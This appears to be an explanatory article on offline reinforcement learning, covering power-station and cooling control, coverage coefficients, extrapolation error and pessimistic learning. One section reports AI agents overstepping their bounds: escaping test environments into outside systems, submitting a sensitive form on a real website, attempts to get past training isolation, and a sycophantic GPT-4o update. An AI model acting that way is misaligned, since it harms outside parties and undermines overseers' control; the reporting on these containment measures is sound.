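Large industrial plants suit offline learning unusually well. Their sensors record temperatures, flows and valve settings continuously, often for years, and an unplanned shutdown is expensive. In *DeepThermal*, Zhan and colleagues (2022) describe a system that learned from a power station's operating history how to burn coal more efficiently, with no exploration during training. Four large coal-fired power stations in China have used it. A bad setting in such a station can waste fuel, increase pollution or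 damage the boiler, so operators are unlikely to let an untrained system experiment with the controls. For the same reason, operators keep to a narrow range of settings, so the logs contain little data outside that range.

Other plants can tolerate some experiments. *Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic and colleagues, 2018) describes a Google system that learned to control the temperature and airflow on a server floor after a few hours of exploration, during which it varied its controls randomly within safe limits. Air warms gradually, and the staff can switch back to the old controller if it gets too warm. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo and colleagues (2022) reported energy savings of about 9% and 13% from live tests at two sites.

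The server floor and the boiler differ mainly in how much warning operators get and whether they can reverse an action in time. The price of the equipment matters less, since a server floor can also be worth a great deal. In a chemical plant where a wrong setting could cause an explosion, workers and neighbours are also at risk, and no energy saving would justify experimenting near such a setting.

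### Systems that talk to users

Live exploration is easiest in conversation. A company can show a new version of a chatbot to 1% of its users, compare their reactions with everyone else's, and repeat the test every week. Each trial costs very little and doesn't break any machines. The objections are that users may not know they are in an experiment and that the harm is hard to see.

Facebook provided a well-known example before chatbots were common. *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes a study of 689,003 people. The researchers reduced the share of positive or negative posts that users saw for a week and measured the emotional words in what those users then wrote. The effect was very small, but the journal published an expression of concern because the researchers had relied on users' agreement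 to Facebook's data policy, so users might not have had the chance to give informed consent or opt out.

User ratings can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. In small live comparisons, users had seemed to like the new version. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A user in distress may rate such a reply highly, so more live experiments of this kind would have strengthened the error.

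Instead of letting a chatbot explore on live users, developers can draw on enormous stores of conversations and ratings. In the usual training method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns from their judgements to predict which reply a person would prefer. The chatbot then writes new replies and receives its rewards from that second model, so it can explore without users having to read its early attempts. The chatbot's own replies keep supplying new data, so this is not offline reinforcement learning. Developers have recently adopted a similar compromise for agents that act on the web.

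### AI agents and the live internet

An AI agent that browses the web and operates computers can affect people who have no connection with its developer, but the developer still wants it to practise. *AI agents are going rogue* (Shao, 2026) attributes this to a shift towards reinforcement learning, which AI companies made because predicting human text gave diminishing returns and free human data began to run short. The same article counts more than 100 incidents in which agents overstepped their bounds, some by breaking out of test environments and into the systems of outside organisations.

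Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted live access in October 2026. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), Anthropic disconnected all its internal evaluations from the internet until it could guarantee control of its agents. Three days earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) had described a group of unintended actions on real websites, which the company judged to have had minimal real-world impact and to be much less severe than incidents it had reported before. Even small harms can justify a restriction if the developer cannot be confident that the next one will also be small.

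OpenAI went further and disabled live internet access during the training of its advanced models, a decision it announced on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to the post, models in development may not yet have completed their safety training, unlike the models that customers use. Website owners could object to these models for the same reason that hospitals object to half-trained policies. *OpenAI says it will no longer train its AI models* (Ammon News, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were the current state of alignment research, of its monitoring and of internet security. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI intends to keep the restriction until it has developed stronger security measures.

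OpenAI uses stored web pages instead of the live web for the reinforcement learning of all its frontier models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains that OpenAI saves and indexes large numbers of real pages so that agents can search and browse the copies. The agents can still run code and use a computer within the limits of each task.

#### The cost of isolation

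People at AI companies had argued that cutting training off from the internet was nearly impossible. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune*, as quoted by Ammon News, that separating data centres from the internet would practically require research teams to work inside them, "in Iowa or wherever else". He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this burden for a company acting alone.

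His objection applies best to complete isolation, which OpenAI has not attempted. Its facilities still need outside connections to collect measurements, keep logs and check identities, as 凤凰网 notes, so its researchers do not have to move to Iowa. Partial isolation is cheaper but leaves routes that a capable agent might exploit. OpenAI tested the barriers with its own strongest models and found weaknesses, which it then worked to fix. Kitson reports that the company believes its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get past the barriers, but admits that future models may find weaknesses nobody knows about.

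Live access can also interrupt training. According to Kitson, OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks after one of its models reached the internet through a configuration error on September 20. Adler's point about acting alone is also weaker now that two leading competitors have restricted access, although Anthropic's reported decision concerned evaluations and OpenAI's policy centres on training. Neither company has published figures for how much money isolation costs or how much it limits its models' abilities, so the size of the burden is still a matter of opinion.

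#### Offline without a fixed set of actions

"Offline" in OpenAI's announcement means disconnected. The agent still chooses its own searches, follows links in an order that perhaps no person ever has, and learns from the results. This is therefore online learning in an environment made partly of recordings.

A log of somebody's browsing contains only the results of the links that person clicked. With a stored copy of the web pages, the agent can follow any link whose destination was saved, so it can try alternatives and correct a wrong estimate. The hospital's file has the same limit as the browsing log, because it contains what happened to each patient on the dose the doctor chose but not what another dose would have done.

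Cached pages work only for actions that read. They don't include later prices or news, and pages that nobody saved are missing. They also cannot react to what the agent does. Buying a product should reduce the stock, and a forum post may draw an angry reply or change another person's mind. Developers can build some of these reactions. WebArena, a research project that 凤凰网 describes, provides working imitations of a shopping site, a forum and a platform for software projects. If the task is to create a project, WebArena checks that the project exists on the site. Ammon News reports that OpenAI also uses simulated versions of the internet alongside its cached copies.

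Such imitations include only the effects that their designers thought of. Anthropic lists several unintended actions by Claude, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. An agent could learn how to fill in the fields from a saved copy of that page, but not what happens to the people who receive the form.

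## What a fixed data set cannot reveal

Suppose the hospital's doctors had never given the high dose, and the file held only the 900 low-dose and 100 medium-dose patients. The high dose could cure 90% of patients in one possible world and 20% in another, while the low dose cures 60% and the medium dose 70% in both. Since no doctor chose the high dose, any particular file is equally likely in both worlds. As in Heaven or Hell, a learning algorithm cannot tell the worlds apart, so it recommends the high dose with the same probability p in both.

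Let p be the probability that the algorithm chooses the high dose, and suppose the next best dose cures 70% of patients. If the high dose cures 90%, the algorithm's expected loss is at least 20(1 − p) percentage points. If the high dose cures only 20%, the expected loss is at least 50p. These two bounds are equal at p = 2/7, where each is about 14 points, and any other p makes one of them larger. Every algorithm therefore has an expected loss of at least 14 points in one of the two cases.

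Adding a million more patients on the low and medium doses to the file would not make the two worlds any easier to tell apart. A learner that could give the high dose to ten patients, however, would almost certainly find out which world it was in. The hospital can still recommend the medium dose and accept that it may be missing a better treatment. That is often sensible, but it rests on a judgement about which mistake would be worse, and the file contains no evidence for or against that judgement.

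### Measuring coverage

Records often contain a few cases of an action rather than none, so theorists need a measure of how thin the evidence is. They compare how often a policy would take an action in a state with how often that pair of state and action appears in the records. For a policy π that acts over many steps, the usual measure is the discounted share of its time that it spends on each pair:

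d(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. If μ(s, a) is the pair's share of the records, the *concentrability coefficient* of the policy is the largest ratio between the two:

C = max d(s, a) / μ(s, a), over all pairs (s, a)

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) defines 0/0 as 0 and any other number divided by 0 as infinity. A pair that the policy never visits therefore does not increase C, but C is infinite if the policy visits even one pair that is missing from the records.

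The hospital's original file of 1,004 patients has one state and one decision, so d is just the probability that the policy gives each dose.

| Policy | Calculation | C |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe as the doctors did | every ratio is 1 | 1 |
| Always the low dose | 1 ÷ (900/1,004) | 1.1 |
| Always the medium dose | 1 ÷ (100/1,004) | 10 |
| Always the high dose | 1 ÷ (4/1,004) | 251 |

The coefficient limits what any algorithm can achieve. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for problems with a single decision, if the best action has a coefficient C\* of at least 2, no algorithm working from N records can guarantee an expected loss much below √(C\*/N). If the high dose is the best one, this limit is √(251/1,004) = 0.5, ignoring a constant factor. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, so a possible loss of that size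 makes the file nearly useless for choosing a dose.

The same figure is 1/√4, where 4 is the number of high-dose patients. Only records of the best action improve the bound. If the hospital added 9,000 low-dose patients, N would rise to 10,004 and C\* to 2,501, and the result would still be 0.5.

### One good policy or every policy

Older theory usually required a small coefficient for every possible policy at once. In the hospital example, this all-policy coefficient is 251, the figure for the worst-covered dose. Records gathered safely will never meet this requirement. In driving, for example, some policy swerves into oncoming traffic, so the logs would have to contain enough of these swerves in every situation where a car could make one.

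Rashidinejad and colleagues study a much weaker requirement, *single-policy* coverage, under which the records need to cover only what the best policy would do. If the medium dose is best, the relevant coefficient in the hospital is 10 rather than 251, no matter how rare the high dose is. A driving log with no crashes can meet this requirement, as long as it contains good driving.

The size of C\* also affects whether imitation is enough. At C\* = 1, the records come from the best policy, and the learner should copy it. In a problem with a single decision, C\* below 2 means the best action makes up more than half of the records. Choosing the most common action then fails with a probability that shrinks exponentially as records accumulate. Above 2, this method can fail however many records there are. In the hospital example, it would choose the low dose even if the file held a million patients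 in the same proportions.

Single-policy coverage is hard to verify because nobody knows beforehand which policy is best. An analyst can calculate each dose's coefficient but cannot tell which one is C\*. The learner must also avoid choosing a poorly covered alternative that looks good by luck, such as a dose given to only four patients, all of whom recovered.

### The price of passive data

Steier (2025) observes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that an online learner can explore to improve its data's coverage, whereas an offline learner must rely on the coverage of the data it is given. For a single decision, the difference can be small. If doctors assigned each of three doses to a random third of patients, the data would be almost as useful as data gathered by an active learner. When decisions follow one another, relying on existing coverage can be a severe disadvantage.

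Consider a lock with four buttons that opens after ten correct presses in a row. One button is correct at each position, and a wrong press ends the attempt. Someone records attempts made by pressing buttons at random. The chance that an attempt opens the lock is

(1/4)¹⁰ = 1/1,048,576

so even a million recorded attempts have only about a 61% chance of including a success.

A learner that operates the lock itself and can see how far each attempt gets can work out the code one position at a time. It tries the buttons at the first position until one works, then starts every later attempt with that button and tests the second position in the same way. With four buttons and ten positions, this takes at most 40 attempts.

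The records also show how far each attempt got, which an offline learner can use. In 1,000 random attempts, about 250 get past the first position, 62 past the second, 16 past the third, 4 past the fourth and 1 past the fifth. The learner can work out the first few buttons but has almost no data on the rest. The active learner does better because it uses each discovery to decide what to try next, while three quarters of the random presser's attempts continue to fail at the first button. The two-worlds problem arises again here, because two locks that differ only in their tenth button produce identical records until some attempt gets the first nine right, which happens about once in 262,144 attempts.

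A policy that opens the lock always makes the correct tenth press, while the random presser makes it in one attempt out of 1,048,576, so the coverage ratio at that step is 1,048,576.

#### The lower bound

Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of example into a general theorem. They consider environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and an algorithm that must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. In the worst case, the number of recorded episodes it needs is at least of the order of

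A^min(S − 1, H) × ln(1/δ) / ε²

The lock has ten positions and a dead end, so S is 11, H is 10 and the first factor is 4¹⁰ again. The other factors allow for noisy rewards and for the required accuracy and confidence.

The theorem assumes a logging policy chosen before any data is collected and without knowledge of the environment. The policy may respond to the current state but not to anything earlier. The theorem also requires the algorithm to succeed in every environment of the given size. Under these conditions the bound is nearly tight, because estimating the transition probabilities from random logs and planning with them takes roughly that many episodes.

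The exponent is the smaller of S − 1 and H, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially only when episodes are long and there are many states. With only two states, the exponent is 1 however long the episodes are, because a random logger keeps returning to the same states and soon tries every action there.

Xiao and colleagues prove that a uniformly random logging policy is the best in the worst case. A hospital cannot use such a policy because it would assign treatments at random, regardless of a patient's condition. Real logs come from people, whose habits can make coverage much better or much worse. Suppose the person at the lock has a favourite button at each position, pressing it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If all ten favourites are correct, about one attempt in 35 opens the lock, but if none is correct, an opening takes ten billion attempts on average.

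This limits what the theorem implies for records made by experts. Doctors are not blind loggers, because they have already learned from training and earlier patients which treatments tend to work. Xiao and colleagues criticize researchers for nearly always testing offline methods on what they consider unrealistic data, generated by a slightly noisy version of a near-optimal policy. But such data is fairly realistic for medicine and driving, because most recorded decisions there come from competent people.

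Expert records are less reliable, however, for learning to do better than the experts. Another result shows that even if the logging policy is within 2ε of the best policy and the learner only has to halve that gap, the number of episodes needed is exponential in the worst case, because the improvement may require a long sequence of choices that the logger hardly ever makes.

Learning takes far fewer samples if someone can put the system into any chosen state and record what each action does there. For the lock, 40 presses are enough, one for each button at each position, and in general the number of samples grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Xiao and colleagues find it hard to imagine such sampling outside a simulator. A hospital, for example, cannot put a patient into a chosen state of septic shock to see what a drug does.

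### Why good coverage may still not suffice

In the cases so far, a learner could in principle keep a separate estimate for every state and action. With camera images or full medical histories, there are far too many states, and most appear in the records once or never. The learner instead chooses from a set of candidate Q-functions, such as all those a particular neural network can represent. One might hope that learning will succeed if the records cover every policy well and the true Q-function of the best policy is among the candidates. Theorists call the second condition *realizability*. In ordinary supervised learning, the equivalent of realizability is enough to learn from a moderate amount of data.

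Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this hope false in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. They constructed problems with two actions and only two candidate Q-functions, in which the all-policy coefficient is at most 16 and the candidates include the correct values for every policy. Any algorithm with fewer records than about the cube root of the number of states does badly in at least one of these problems. With 10¹⁸ states, an algorithm needs at least about a million records to choose between the two candidates, and the number of states can be arbitrarily large.

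The proof relies on what Foster and colleagues call *over-coverage*, meaning that the records include states no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that matter. An online learner would never encounter the unreachable states, so these correlations would not affect it. Because real records may not contain unreachable states, Foster and colleagues also proved a second version, in which all the data come from policies that someone could follow. The required number of records still grows with the number of states, unless it is already exponential in the coverage coefficient or in the effective length of the task.

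A stronger condition on the candidates removes the difficulty. A set of candidates is *Bellman complete* if applying the full Q-learning update to any candidate, rather than moving toward it in small steps, always gives a function in the set. Without completeness, the learner may have to replace the updated function with the nearest candidate, which carries an error into the next update. Jiang and Xie describe a classic example in which the estimates diverge even with unlimited data and the correct function among the candidates. They also note that adding candidates can destroy completeness, so using a bigger network does not reliably fix the problem.

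Completeness and coverage of every policy are together enough for efficient learning. But safely gathered records offer single-policy coverage at best, and *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) proves that completeness and realizability do not suffice there. The construction can be pictured as a building where two doors lead into a million rooms, and each room leads to desk A or desk B. One door leads only to rooms for desk A and the other only to rooms for desk B, but the learner does not know which is which. At desk B, the action that people always took in the past earns a reward of 1. At desk A, the rewarded action is one of two that nobody has ever recorded. The best policy is to go to desk B and take the usual action, and the records cover that policy well.

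The learner must find the right door, but each record covers only one step, showing either which room a door led to or which desk a room led to. To connect a door with a desk, the learner needs the same room in both kinds of record. With a million rooms, it needs around 1,000 records of each kind before a match becomes likely. The only other clue is that the door to desk B gives a reward slightly more often, and detecting a difference of one percentage point takes about 10,000 records. Recording whole episodes would solve this small example, but Liu, Snyder and Wei extend the result to longer tasks where even complete episodes do not help enough.

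The candidate Q-functions do not help either, because they assign every room the same value. With only four candidates, the learner already knows the values within narrow limits but still cannot tell which door to choose. Liu, Snyder and Wei show that learning becomes feasible under further conditions, such as when the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best.

| What the records cover | Condition on the candidates | Are moderately many records always enough? |
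|---|---|---|
| Every policy | Realizable | No |
| Every policy | Realizable and complete | Yes |
| The best policy only | Realizable and complete | No |
| The best policy only | Realizable and complete, with a clearly best action in every state | Yes |

These are all worst-case results, and the negative ones come from environments built to be difficult, so learning from a given hospital's records may still work. But they mean that a developer cannot certify a policy by showing that the records cover it well and that the network can represent the right values.

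### Fixed preferences and fresh replies

Language models allow an unusually direct comparison between fixed and fresh data, because developers can tune the same model with either. Both methods start from a file of prompts, each with two replies and a judgement about which is better. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the developer adjusts the model on this file alone, making the preferred replies more probable relative to the rejected ones. In the online method, which is the usual one for chatbots, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, on the file and then uses it to score the language model's new replies. The online method also penalises the language model for drifting too far from the reference model, which is the model that training started with.

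Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, analysed the two methods by treating a prompt as the state and a whole reply as the action. They proved that DPO needs *global* coverage to guarantee a good result, meaning the ratio must stay below some limit for every possible policy. The reference model must then give every possible reply at least a certain probability. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ five-word replies, so the limit would have to be at least 10²⁰. The online method needs only *local* coverage, where the limit applies only to policies that stay close to the reference model.

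Suppose there are three possible replies, and the reference model writes each of the first two half the time and never writes the third, so the third is not in the data set. DPO depends only on how the probabilities of the recorded replies compare with each other. A model that gives the three replies probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% therefore gets the same DPO score as one that gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. In the online method, a model that began to favour the third reply would write it, and the drift penalty would apply.

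Song and colleagues used this insight to improve DPO. Their method, HyPO, keeps the fixed comparisons but also has the model write new replies during training. Nobody judges these replies, which are used only to measure and penalise drift from the reference model. In summarising online posts, a model with 2.8 billion parameters won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4 after HyPO, compared with 44.4% after DPO. It also drifted less with HyPO.

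Coverage does not explain the whole advantage of fresh replies. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that the reward model learns only from the old file, so its scores for new replies add no information about what people prefer. They also prove that under idealised conditions the online and offline methods have the same best solution, regardless of coverage. Yet in their summarisation experiments the online method did clearly better, even though both methods used the same starting model, human judgements, optimiser and kind of drift penalty. Nearly tripling the number of fresh training examples brought almost no further gain, so the quantity of data does not explain the difference either.

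Swamy and colleagues favor the explanation that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A reward model can learn to judge from limited data, and the language model then needs to search only among ways of writing that a simple reward model would score highly. If so, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing, and they tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training gained at most about one percentage point. It gained nothing when the score measured overlap with a particular human-written summary, which a judge would have to know. Both results fit the explanation, though they come from small models and a single type of task.

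The value of fresh replies is easier to explain when someone judges them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of DPO in which the current model writes a batch of replies, receives judgements on them and updates before writing the next batch. Each update brings the model closer to the target, so the next batch covers the target better. The number of judgements needed for an error of ε grows in proportion to ln(1/ε), compared with 1/ε² in the worst case for any method restricted to replies from the original model. At ε = 0.01 these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000. The result assumes that the batches are large enough, that the judgements follow a standard statistical model and that preferences depend linearly on known features of the replies.

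Kim and colleagues also show that careful planning can replace much of this interaction. Two rounds are enough if the developer chooses the most informative comparisons between replies. Passive data are inefficient partly because nobody chose them to suit the later learner.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference training can expose ranking errors that fixed comparisons hide, but is still limited by what the model produces. Judgments of fresh replies can't cover a kind of reply the model never writes.

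### When generalisation fills the gaps

Generalisation can let an exploring agent avoid some dangerous trials, and it can also help a learner that has only recorded data. Strict coverage may therefore be more than such a learner needs.

Theory supports this up to a point. Suppose a warehouse robot has carried light loads slowly, heavy loads slowly and light loads fast, but never a heavy load fast. A policy that carries heavy loads fast has an infinite concentrability coefficient because the records don't contain that combination. But suppose the effects of weight and speed simply add up. A slow trip with a light load is worth 10, a heavy load reduces this by 2, and going fast increases it by 3. The learner can work out both effects from the records and correctly predict 10 − 2 + 3 = 11 for a fast trip with a heavy load. Jiang and Xie give the general version. If values depend linearly on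 known features and the candidates are complete, the records need to cover only the directions in feature space that the policy uses, even if they lack the exact actions.

Song and colleagues use the same idea to explain why DPO often makes both the preferred and the rejected replies less probable. In their example there are three replies, and the features of the second lie exactly halfway between those of the first and the third. The data set does not contain the third reply. If people prefer the second reply to the first, a linear model will rate the third higher still. If each reply starts with a probability of one third, tuning might change the probabilities to 9%, 24% and 67%. The preferred reply becomes less probable because tuning shifts probability to the third reply, which nobody compared. This shift is correct if preferences really are linear.

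Each of these predictions depends on an assumption that rules out one of the two worlds. Assuming that weight and speed have separate effects rules out the world in which the robot tips over when it carries a heavy load at high speed. But that robot would have produced the same records. The learner would still predict 11, and testing the model on held-back trips would not reveal the mistake, because no recorded trip combined a heavy load with high speed.

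The assumption therefore needs support from somewhere else. An engineer can calculate from the robot's centre of gravity whether it will tip, and that calculation replaces the evidence from the missing trips. Prediction is also safer between recorded cases than beyond them. If the hospital had records of thousands of patients on the low and high doses, an intermediate result for a dose in between would be a fair guess for most drugs. If it had records of only the low and medium doses, a straight line through their results of 60% and 70% would predict 80% for an equally spaced high dose, even if that dose were toxic.

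## Errors about untried actions and the cost of caution

If there is only one decision to make, a wrong guess about an untried action, such as an 80% cure rate for a toxic dose, misleads the learner about that action alone. The guess does more damage in a sequence of decisions, because Q-learning calculates the values of earlier actions from its estimates for later ones. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem *extrapolation error*, meaning a wrong estimate of an action's value caused by having little or no data on that action.

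### How a wrong estimate spreads

Suppose a delivery robot passes three junctions on its way to a customer. The log holds hundreds of trips, and the robot went straight at every junction on all of them. Going straight earns a reward of −1 at each of the first two junctions, for battery use, and 10 at the third, where the robot delivers the parcel. With γ = 0.9, the correct value of going straight is 10 at the third junction, −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 at the second and −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 at the first.

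The third junction also has a staircase. A robot that took it would fall and break, for a reward of −100, but no robot ever has. A neural network produces an estimate for every action, including those it has no data on, and for the staircase it happens to produce 20. The Q-learning update takes the maximum over all available actions, so it uses the 20 and ignores the correct 10:

second junction: −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17

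first junction: −1 + 0.9 × 17 = 14.3

Both estimates are now more than twice the correct value, although the log contains hundreds of accurate records of both moves. The finished policy drives to the third junction and takes the stairs.

An online learner would probably lose one robot this way and then correct its estimate. An offline learner never updates the staircase estimate directly, because an update needs a record of the action and the data has none. Further training only copies the mistaken estimate of 20 back to the earlier junctions more exactly.

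The network's estimate could just as easily have been too low, which would have done no harm here because taking the maximum discards low estimates. Errors that cancel out on average can therefore still cause overestimates. Suppose a state has ten unrecorded actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is independently either 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. The highest estimate is then 1 unless all ten are too low, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

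Generalisation can also make the error grow with each round of training. A machine that earns 1 per step forever has a value of 10 at γ = 0.9. Suppose the network always rates some unrecorded action 20% above the recorded one, because the two look similar. Each round of training then replaces the estimate Q with 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 × Q. Starting from zero, the estimate grows without limit, reaching about 574 after 50 rounds and 27,000 after 100.

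Missing records are the simplest cause of extrapolation error, but Fujimoto and colleagues list two more. When an action's result depends partly on chance, a few records may misrepresent its usual result. A network trained on the whole log also fits common situations best, so it may be inaccurate in rarer ones that the new policy would often meet.

Levine and colleagues point out that only the actions can be unfamiliar during training, since every state in the calculation comes from the log. Once the policy is deployed, it also reaches unfamiliar states. They describe a typical pattern in a simulated running task, where the learned policy's return rises and then collapses as training continues. A larger data set did not generally prevent the collapse, so the problem differs from ordinary overfitting. A developer would like to stop training at the peak, but measuring the return directly requires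 running the policy, which offline learning is meant to avoid.

### Failure on good records

One might expect these problems to disappear with plenty of good data. Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward without falling. They used DDPG, a standard method for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the force on a joint. In each of three experiments, a new DDPG agent learned only from data that another DDPG agent had produced:

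- In the "final buffer" experiment, the data were a million steps from the other agent's whole training, with a lot of random noise in its actions to improve coverage.
- In the "concurrent" experiment, both agents trained at the same time on the same records, but only one of them acted.
- In the "imitation" experiment, the data were a million steps by an agent that had finished training.

In all three experiments, the new agent did much worse than the one that supplied its data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. In the imitation experiment, it needed only to copy the expert, but it soon began to choose actions the expert never took because it had no evidence that they were bad. Expert records therefore suit behavioural cloning but can mislead ordinary Q-learning.

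Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning, which chooses only among actions that resemble recorded ones. One network learns which actions are typical in each state and generates several. A second network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. This was the only method they tested that matched or beat the recorded policy in every task. It also did much better than a demonstrator who acted at random 30% of the time and imprecisely otherwise, but cloning did better on pure expert data.

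They also proved that a simple version of the method does at least as well as the recorded policy from any recorded state, if chance plays no part in the environment and the log contains complete sequences. Without chance, a single record shows exactly what an action does, which is far from true in medicine.

### Learning from another agent's data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the concurrent setting in more detail. Their design follows a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein. Two young animals had the same visual experience, but only the one that controlled the movement learned to see properly.

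In the "tandem" version, an active agent learns as it plays an Atari video game. A passive agent has the same network design and trains on the same data in the same order, but it never chooses a move during training. The two networks differ only in their random starting values. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

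The likely reason is that the two agents make different mistakes. The active agent tries the moves it overrates, so the data correct its errors. The passive agent overrates other moves, which the active agent may rarely try.

Ostrovski and colleagues then tested whether the backward spread of errors caused the passive agent's failure. They trained it on target values calculated entirely by the active agent's networks, so that its own overestimates could not spread. The passive agent stopped overestimating but still failed in all but the easiest games. The spread of errors therefore worsens the problem but is not its root cause. In the delivery example, a robot that overrated the staircase itself would still take the stairs, even if its estimates for the first two junctions were perfect.

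In another experiment, they trained an agent, copied it, and froze the original. The original kept playing, and the copy continued training on the data from those games. The copy started out playing exactly like the original, so the data showed the games as it would have played them itself, yet its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. Passive training can therefore ruin an agent that already plays well, in addition to failing to train a new one.

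The result depends on how freely the network can generalise. When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only that last layer, it played as well as the active agent. Extra training on the same data made an ordinary passive agent worse. More random moves by the active agent helped because they produced more data on rarely chosen actions, but a hospital or a car company must avoid random moves.

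When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. This is encouraging where limited live practice is possible, but it doesn't help where the first bad move could kill someone.

The agents in these experiments used a standard online method with no protection against poorly recorded actions. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that, without strong added constraints, such training is unstable on almost any fixed data set. Most offline methods add such constraints, usually a form of pessimism.

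### Pessimism in the hospital

In the hospital example, a pessimistic learner can calculate a low-end value for each dose with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. If n patients received a dose and a share p̂ of them recovered, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true cure rate is no lower than

p̂ − √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the medium dose has a margin of √(3.0/200) ≈ 0.12, so its lower bound is 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

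| Dose | Patients | Share recovered | Lower bound at 95% | Lower bound at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.549 |
| Medium | 100 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.548 |
| High | 4 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

At 95% confidence, the learner chooses the medium dose. A learner that chose by the share of patients who recovered would pick the high dose, based on four patients. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rather loose bound, but an exact calculation for four recoveries out of four still gives a lower bound of only 0.47.

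Pessimism matters more when many options have little data. Suppose the file also listed 20 rare treatments, each given to four patients and each with a true cure rate of 50%. The chance that all four patients recover on at least one of these treatments is 1 − (15/16)²⁰, or about 72%. A learner that picks the treatment with the best record will then usually pick one whose results were lucky. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this a *spurious correlation*, because the same chance recoveries that inflate a treatment's estimate also lead the learner to choose it.

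#### What the learner never finds out

Suppose the high dose actually cures 90% of patients. The hospital gives everyone the medium dose, and about 700 of the next 1,000 patients recover instead of 900. Their records raise the lower bound for the medium dose to about 0.66, while the bound for the high dose stays at 0.39. The gap between the bounds has widened, so the learner keeps choosing the medium dose, and about 200 fewer patients recover in every further 1,000 than would have with the high dose. An optimistic learner would have tried the high dose at once and discovered its high cure rate, but if the dose had been poisonous, it would have discovered that only by harming patients.

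Pessimism is a choice about which mistakes to avoid, and a neutral analysis of the same data can favor a different dose. A Bayesian who began by considering every cure rate equally likely would now expect the high dose to cure 5/6 of patients (83%) and the medium dose 70%, and so would recommend the high dose. A doctor who knows that drugs of this kind often become toxic at high doses would start from a different prior and might well agree with the pessimist.

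The result also depends on how cautious the learner is. Above about 98.9% confidence, the learner chooses the low dose over the medium one because the records include nine times as many patients on the low dose. The low dose cured 60% of patients, while the doctors' own mixture of doses cured 61.2%, so a learner that requires 99% confidence may do slightly worse than the doctors whose records it learned from.

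### The guarantee

Jin and colleagues proved what pessimism achieves over a sequence of H decisions. Their algorithm needs a margin Γ(s, a) for every state and action at each step h, wide enough that with probability at least 1 − ξ all its estimates lie within their margins. It starts with the last decision, subtracts the margin from each estimate, and picks the action with the highest result. It then passes that reduced value back to the previous decision and repeats the process. If the margins hold, the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

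V\*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2 × Σ E_π\*[ Γₕ(sₕ, aₕ) ], summed over steps h = 1 to H

The left side is the return the learner loses relative to the best policy π\*, starting from state s. The right side is twice the average total margin along the *best* policy's trajectories. Actions that the best policy avoids do not appear on the right side, so pessimism can work with single-policy coverage, and poor coverage of those other actions in the log does not loosen the bound.

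The reasoning is short for a single decision. The chosen action is worth at least its lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound because the learner picked the action with the highest one. The best action's lower bound is at most two margins below its true value, since the estimate may be up to one margin too low and the learner subtracts another. The chosen action is therefore at most two margins worse than the best action.

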